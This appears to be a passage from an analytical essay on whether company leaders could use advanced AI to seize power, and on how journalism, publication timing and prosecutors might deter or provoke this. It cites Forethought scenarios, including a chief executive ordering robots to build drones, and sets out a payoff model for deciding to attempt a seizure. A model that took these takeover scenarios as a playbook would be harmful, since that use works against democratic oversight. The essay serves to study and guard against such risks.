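Cutting the power is a weaker check on protected leaders, because the government would have to want to do it. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces might be using the same model, so switching it off would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Copies of the model could also be running in other countries. An order to seize a site works only if the people or machines that receive it obey. Forethought notes that 60 troops were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey in 1967, because small forces can succeed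 when larger ones hesitate. Publication could help, because officers who already know what a leader has done, and know that their colleagues know, are less likely to be confused about whose orders to follow.

AI may also never become decisive in the way the argument requires. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls because research judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, though it sells AI and benefits when people expect rapid progress. Controlling a country also differs from proving theorems because it depends on other people's reactions and on physical force. If AI remains a very powerful tool that several companies possess, their leaders will stay dependent or at most protected, and the earlier cases will remain a good guide.

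In Forethought's scenarios, a company's leaders must gain a large lead, keep it, and convert it into force without anyone stopping them. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build up weapons directly and in secret than to accumulate industrial power more slowly. The slower route would give reporters more time to notice.

### Could exposure provoke a seizure of power?

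In another of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that has grown too powerful, and the chief executive responds by ordering robots to manufacture an army of small drones. A newspaper story could provoke a similar response if it made the chief executive likely to go to prison.

The leader's choice can be put in simple terms. Let p be the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds, W the value of success, L the loss from failure and S the value of not trying. The leader tries if

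pW − (1 − p)L > S.

Suppose success is worth W = 100 to a leader, failure means a loss of L = 50, and the probability of success is p = 0.3. An attempt is then worth 30 − 35 = −5. A leader whose secure post is worth S = 20 will not try. If a press story makes prosecution likely and reduces S to −30, the attempt becomes the better option.

But waiting is risky if the leader's models are improving. Suppose nobody publishes and two years later p has risen to 0.9. The attempt is then worth 90 − 5 = 85, so a leader who cares only about these payoffs will try anyway, and will probably succeed. Early publication would have provoked an attempt with a 70% chance of failure. Silence would be the better choice only if p were unlikely to rise, or if the leader would never have tried unless cornered.

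The danger is greatest after the leader learns of the story and before anyone can act on it. Reporters normally ask the people they accuse for comment before publishing, which is fair and catches mistakes. A leader with a capable model might need only a day's warning to delete logs or attack a newsroom's computers. Reporters could reduce the risk by placing copies of the evidence with partners in several countries before asking for comment, as ICIJ's network allowed in 2016. Prosecutors could reduce it further by securing the company's records and suspending the leader's access to its models before announcing a case.

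Many leaders would never reach this point. Forethought thinks that people who might seize power are often opportunists, who would take a chance if it came but would not work for years to create one. Requiring two people to approve any use of an unrestricted model could be enough to stop an opportunist. If a company quietly dropped that rule, a reporter who found out would have a story worth printing before anyone had misused the model.
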